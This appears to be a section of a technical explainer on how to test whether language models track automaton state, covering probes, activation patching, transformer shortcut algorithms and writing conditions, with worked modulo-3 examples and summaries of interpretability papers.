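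| Information in the activations | All random strings | Only r1 and r2 | r1 and r2 after a long run of a's |
|---|---|---|---|
| last verdict | 66.7% | 50% | 50% |
| last three tokens | 88.9% | 83.3% | 50% |
| last five tokens | 96.3% | 94.4% | 50% |
| state | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After a run of `a`'s, the activations might encode the last letter other than `a` instead of the state. To tell which, we can train the probe on histories such as `baaaaa` (r1) and `caaaaa` (r2), then test it on `bbaaaa` and `ccaaaa`. The digits of `bbaaaa` add up to 2, so it leads to r2. Those of `ccaaaa` add up to 4, so it leads to r1.

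A probe that detects the state will be right on both `bbaaaa` and `ccaaaa`, while one that detects the last letter other than `a` will be wrong on both. If the activations contain the total on a simple scale, without reducing it modulo 3, the probe will learn that a total of 1 means r1 and anything higher means r2, so it will be right on `bbaaaa` and wrong on `ccaaaa`.

Dai and colleagues apply a similar idea to hidden Markov models, probing for both the hidden state and the intermediate quantities that different prediction algorithms would compute. For tests on automata, *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) provides a fixed set of 153 hidden automata, with probes and a program that gives the exact answers.

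### Transplanting activations

A successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers replace some activations from one run of the model with activations from another, a method called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For the modulo-3 automaton, the examiner can run the model on caaaaa and save its activations at the last position, run it normally on baaaaa, and then run it on baaaaa again with the saved activations in place of its own. These are the correct verdicts after a further suffix:

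| Suffix | After baaaaa (r1) | After caaaaa (r2) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 1 |
| ac | 1 | 0 |

If the model's answers follow the transplanted state, they will change from those in the middle column to those in the last. The two-letter suffixes show whether the change persists for another step.

The examiner should also transplant activations from ccaaaa, which leads to r1. The answers should then stay the same, even though the donor's history has different letters. Activations from bbaaaa should have the same effect as those from caaaaa. As a further control, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) adds random vectors of the same size as the intended change, to check that an arbitrary disturbance of that size does not have the same effect.

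In a recurrent network, transplanting all the activations has to succeed because the network keeps nothing else from the past, so the informative test is to replace only the part that the probe uses. In a transformer, later positions can still attend to the original b. If the model recomputes the remainder from all the letters, a transplant at the last position may change nothing. A failed transplant at one position is evidence against a running state at that position, but the model may still be computing the correct state elsewhere.

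Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring partial effects by comparing logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. After the suffix c, we can subtract the logit for 1 from the logit for 0. Suppose the difference is 4 after caaaaa, −4 after baaaaa and 2 after the transplant. The transplant has then moved the difference (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 75% of the way from its value after baaaaa to its value after caaaaa.

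They also recommend creating the second prompt by replacing a token with a similar one rather than adding random noise to the input. Noise can put the model in an unfamiliar condition. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, it produced peaks two to five times as high as token replacement did. The automaton makes replacement easy, since changing b to c always gives another valid string of the same length.

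The direction of the transplant also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that restoring a correct answer shows that the transplanted activations are sufficient, while breaking a correct answer shows that the original activations were necessary. If a network stores the remainder in two places and either is enough, replacing one copy may not break the answer, even though the network uses both.

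Several experiments have found information that was readable but had little effect on the model's output. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a linear fit could read a count from the models' activations. Transplanting all the last-layer activations at the final prompt token transferred the donor's answer in all 20 trials per model. Transplanting only the part that the linear fit used never transferred it. That part made up 3 to 9% of the difference between the activations for two counts, so the experiment rules it out without identifying what carried the answer.

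An activation may also control the next token without controlling the model's later behaviour. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory test on a small Qwen model as it reasoned in writing. After a transplant, the next candidate answer the model mentioned was the donor's in 70% of cases, but the model's final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when the researchers changed nothing. A test of memory therefore has to measure later answers too.

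### How a transformer can skip the states

The obvious way to run an automaton is to update its state after every letter. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot use one layer per letter on long strings. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that it often doesn't need to. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

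One kind of shortcut combines the effects of letters instead of updating a state. In the modulo-3 automaton, the effect of any group of letters is to add 0, 1 or 2 to the remainder. Each layer can combine two neighbouring groups, so the groups double in length. At the last position of the string cbacbbcb, this gives:

| After layer | Letters combined | Effect on the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | add 1 |
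| 1 | cb | add 0 |
| 2 | bbcb | add 2 |
| 3 | cbacbbcb | add 1 |

The automaton starts in r0, so it ends in r1. This takes three rounds of combination instead of eight steps, and a string of 1,000 letters would take ten rounds. The network can do the same for every position in parallel, so it can have the correct state at each position without computing it from the state one letter earlier.

Liu and colleagues proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut of this kind. In general, the network has to record where a group of letters takes each state, which for three states is a list of three destinations.

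Soluble automata also have shortcuts in which the number of layers does not depend on the string's length. For parity, one layer is enough. Its attention counts the letters that change the state, and the rest of the layer computes whether the count is odd or even. The same method works for the modulo-3 automaton, since the state depends only on the number of b's plus twice the number of c's. For automata that are not soluble, such as the ball under five cups, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length unless a widely held conjecture about circuits is false.

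Counting is exact in principle, but a trained network may learn the last step only for totals that occurred in training. Suppose it trains on random 20-letter strings over a, b and c. Their digits add up to 20 on average, and never to more than 40. Random 40-letter strings have an average total of 40, so nearly half of them have a total that cannot occur in training. A network that has learned a separate answer for each total, rather than a general rule, has no learned answer for these strings. It may also fail on a string of twenty c's, because each random draw in training has less than a one in three billion chance of producing that string.

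Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 letters. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, although training was unstable. In a harder version, the labels only partly revealed the automaton's state. For an automaton that counted modulo 4, they showed only whether the count was 0, so the other three states shared a label. The transformer predicted these labels with 99.9% accuracy, which shows that a transformer can learn an automaton with hidden states from such labels alone.

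The transformers' success did not carry over to different strings. Their accuracy on parity fell when the share of 1s moved away from one half, the usual share in training, and it fell sharply on longer strings. Long short-term memory networks remained perfect in both tests. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped the transformers with longer strings but did not solve the problem. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests a further reason for the difficulty with longer strings. Transformers that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects seemed to learn largely separate solutions for each length.

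### Two algorithms for tracking rearrangements

Liu and colleagues showed that shortcuts exist and that transformers can learn to give the right answers, but they examined the internals of only a few of the trained networks. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tried to identify the algorithms that trained models use.

Their models had to track the order of three or five objects through a series of rearrangements. The automaton has one state for each possible order, which makes 6 for three objects and 120 for five. The models received only the rearrangements and had to predict the order after each one. Their predictions were not added to the input, so the models could not use earlier predictions to keep track of the order. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and used 90% of them to train models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families.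 In most experiments, they started with a Pythia model that had already been trained on ordinary text.

"(How) Do Language Models Track State?" predicts what probing and activation patching would show for each of four possible algorithms. One of the algorithms relies on parity, which is whether an order of the objects results from an even or an odd number of swaps. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

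| Algorithm | Method | Expected state probe | Expected parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| sequential | one more rearrangement per layer | covers one more position with each layer | improves with the state probe, or not at all |
| parallel | a fixed number of layers for any length | perfect after those layers | perfect after those layers |
| associative | groups of rearrangements that double in length | covers twice as many positions with each layer | improves with the state probe, or not at all |
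| parity-associative | parity first, then the rest by doubling | covers twice as many positions with each layer | perfect after a few layers |

The patching tests used two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. The model ran on one sequence, but with the activations at the first k positions of a chosen layer replaced by those from the other. The tests measured how large k had to be for the model to give the other sequence's final answer.

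In the eight-letter example, only position 1 contains the first letter before the first layer, so k = 1 is enough. With the associative algorithm, that letter's effect is part of the group at position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three, so the required k is 1, 2, 4 and 8. With the sequential algorithm, it would be 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The trained models fell into two groups, which matched the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or fully parallel algorithm. The lack of evidence for the parallel algorithm is surprising for three objects, because a parallel solution then needs only a parity and a count modulo 3.

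In both groups, the state probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth. The parity probe succeeded in early layers of parity-associative models, but only in the final layer or not at all in associative models. With three objects, the state probe on a parity-associative model gave the correct order a probability of about 1/3 after roughly the second layer. We would expect this if the activations contained only the parity, since three of the six orders share each parity.

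Because the probes are linear, they can read the order but not its parity, even though the order determines the parity. If the activations for six states lay at the corners of a regular hexagon, a straight line could separate any one corner from the others, but no straight line could separate alternate corners from the rest. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

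The patching results agreed with the probes. When the two sequences led to orders of the same parity, k followed the doubling pattern in both groups of models. When the parities differed, k still followed that pattern in associative models, but it showed a nearly parallel pattern in parity-associative models because they had already computed the parity in early layers. The attention patterns were consistent with this explanation. In one parity-associative model, an attention head gave clearly more weight to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of the lengths tested, while no head in the comparable associative model did so at more than about 3% of them.

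Models of both kinds were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then failed abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer strings, and they stopped giving the right parity and the right full order at the same length. The parity-associative models could still give the right parity on strings where they no longer gave the right order, so testing parity alone would have overestimated how well they tracked the state.

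Chance partly determined which algorithm a model learned. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up with different algorithms. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity-associative algorithm. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had first trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative algorithm if they had not. Model size made little difference. When the researchers first trained a model to predict only the parity, it then learned the parity-associative algorithm.

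Li and colleagues point out that a model that uses the algorithm must show these patterns, but a model could also show them for other reasons. Each state also had its own label, so none were aliased, and a probe on the last layers may just be detecting the answer the model is about to give. The way the information builds up from layer to layer is stronger evidence.

### Running totals and states on demand

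These models were trained specifically to give the state after every step. Training puts less pressure on a general language model to compute a state before a prediction depends on it.

There is some evidence that language models keep running totals. In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked models to add a list of numbers without writing out the steps. They trained probes to identify the running total at each operator from ten possible sums. The best accuracies were 100%, 99%, 74% and 62% at the second to fifth plus signs, and 37% at the equals sign. All are above the 10% expected by chance, but accuracy falls as more numbers are added.

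Chen and colleagues conclude that the models add sequentially, partly because totals near the start of the list become readable in earlier layers. But the associative algorithm would also produce that order. Their main probes also had an intermediate layer, which lets them find patterns that a linear probe misses but might also let them do some of the addition themselves.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found no running state in a different task. Their prompts describe objects in seven boxes, then put objects in, remove them or move them between boxes. A prompt ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the final word. These are the results for CodeLlama-13B, a model released in 2023:

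| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| which box, if any, contains a given object | below 30% | about 12% |
| whether the object is in the box that the prompt asks about | nearly 90% | about 50% |

The scores include only objects that the prompt mentions. "Not present" is the right answer for all the others, so if they were included, a probe could score highly by always giving that answer. Testing only on aliased states is the same precaution.

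The model thus had good information about the box in question but little about the others. Probes on earlier parts of the prompt could not recover the changing contents either. The model appeared to gather the relevant information all at once when it reached the question, rather than apply the changes one after another in successive layers.

The results for removing an object from a box show why the patching step is necessary. A probe could detect the removal from the activations at either the object's name or the box's number. But only erasing the signal at the object's name made the model mention the object again. The model did not use the information at the box's number, even though it was more specific.

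This led Tang and colleagues to predict an error that the usual tests would miss. If the model marks an object as removed without regard to the box, "Remove the hat from Box 0" should make it treat a hat in Box 3 as removed too. CodeLlama-13B made this kind of mistake in 84% of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%. Erasing the removal signal fixed 66% and 59% of the mistakes, respectively.

Li and colleagues' models built up their states across layers, while these models did not. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects explains the difference, since the model can look up each name when it needs it. The modulo-3 automaton is more like Chen and colleagues' sums, because no single earlier letter contains the answer.

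In a test on automata, the probe should go where the model has to use the state. That is before every verdict in the transducer task and at the end of the prefix in the sequence completion task. If a probe fails in the middle of the prefix, the model may still have the state at the end.

### When the state is in the text

A model that writes down the state after each letter no longer has to remember it, so any test of memory has to treat written reasoning as a separate condition. For example, GPT-5 may have relied on such notes to get its high scores when it was given a description of the automaton.

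*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* examined what happens inside a transformer that writes out its states step by step, a method usually called chain of thought. It used the three 60-state tasks that Merrill and colleagues had compared. The prompt contains all the moves, and the model then writes the state after each one. The model became almost perfect on sequences up to 100 times as long as its number of layers. Transformers that didn't write out states failed on long sequences, as did variants with repeated layers or with meaningless pause tokens, which add computation but don't record the state.

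To check whether the model relied only on the moves, the researchers trained it on some of the possible moves and tested it on all of them. The model that wrote out states remained perfect, but a long short-term memory (LSTM) network did not. The comparison is not quite fair, because the LSTM read the moves without writing states. When the researchers had it write them, it failed to learn.

Activation patching showed that the model computed the next state mostly in its feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. The late blocks at the last written state had the largest effect, and the final one accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct next state's logit. The 60 states and 60 moves form 3,600 pairs, 60 of which lead to each next state. The researchers could assign 90% of the neurons in the final block to a next state. Compression and distinction,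 which they computed from the sets of active neurons, were close to 1.

They take this as evidence of an automaton inside the model. It is good evidence that the model has learned the transitions, but not that it remembers states. The previous state is already in the text, and the next state is the token the model is about to write. Since every state has its own token, the neurons could represent either the state or the next token. Using an automaton with aliased states and a model that writes only verdicts would distinguish these two possibilities.

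Tests with false notes showed that the model relied heavily on the latest written state. Accuracy fell to 1.7% when that state was false, but an error in an earlier one had almost no effect as long as the latest was correct. After the researchers trained the model on examples with such errors, accuracy rose to 89.6%. Probes suggested that it had learned to recover the true previous state from its own activations at an earlier position, which would mean that a model can have notes and still keep a usable copy of the state in its activations.

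Written states did not solve the problem of length. After training on sequences of up to 20 moves, the model scored as follows:

| Moves | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 24% | 8.8% | 0% |

This is puzzling, because each step needs only one state and one move. A possible explanation is that all the moves come before all the states, so the model has to find the twenty-fifth move when it writes the twenty-fifth state. It may know the transition but look up the wrong move. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they combined written states with attention that favours recent tokens, their transformers stayed accurate on parity strings longer than those in training. An examiner can reduce the problem by presenting one move at a time and having the model write the state directly after it.

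### Allowing or forbidding writing

A test can use the same automata and strings under several writing conditions:

| Condition | What the model may write | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| direct answer | only the verdict | it can find the answer in one pass, perhaps by a shortcut |
| filler | a fixed number of meaningless tokens, then the verdict | it can find the answer with extra computation but no notes |
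| notes | the state after each letter | it can apply the transitions with the state in view |
| altered notes | the remaining states, after the examiner has changed one | whether it relies on the notes or on the letters |

For the last condition, suppose the model has written r1, r2 and r1 for the first three letters of bbcac, and the examiner changes the last r1 to r2. The letters a and c remain. A model that relies on its written states will continue with r2 and r1 and reject the string, while one that works out the state from the letters will continue with r1 and r0 and accept it.

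Direct answers are easy to enforce with an open model. The examiner compares the probabilities of 0 and 1 immediately after the last letter, so the model writes nothing. Commercial models are harder to control because some write reasoning that the user cannot see. The examiner should switch this off where possible and check how many tokens the model has produced. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that each commercial model sometimes got sums wrong, to rule out a hidden calculator. This check would not rule out hidden notes, since a model can make mistakes in its notes too.

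A model can also use verdicts in the prompt as notes, so a strict test of memory should leave them out between the start of the string and the question.

The examiner can also reveal the state occasionally, instead of at every step or not at all. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) does this with rearrangement tasks written as computer code, where occasional print commands show part of the current state. Recurrent networks with suitable update rules did well, but transformers still failed. An examiner could vary the distance between reveals to measure how long a model can keep track of the state without help.

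Activation patching can also be used between runs with and without step-by-step reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives a model the same question both ways and transplants activations from the reasoning run into the direct run. If the direct run then succeeds, the transplanted activations contained something it had lacked. In the modulo-3 task, the examiner should take these activations just before the model writes a state, because those at the written word "r2" may contain little more than the word itself.
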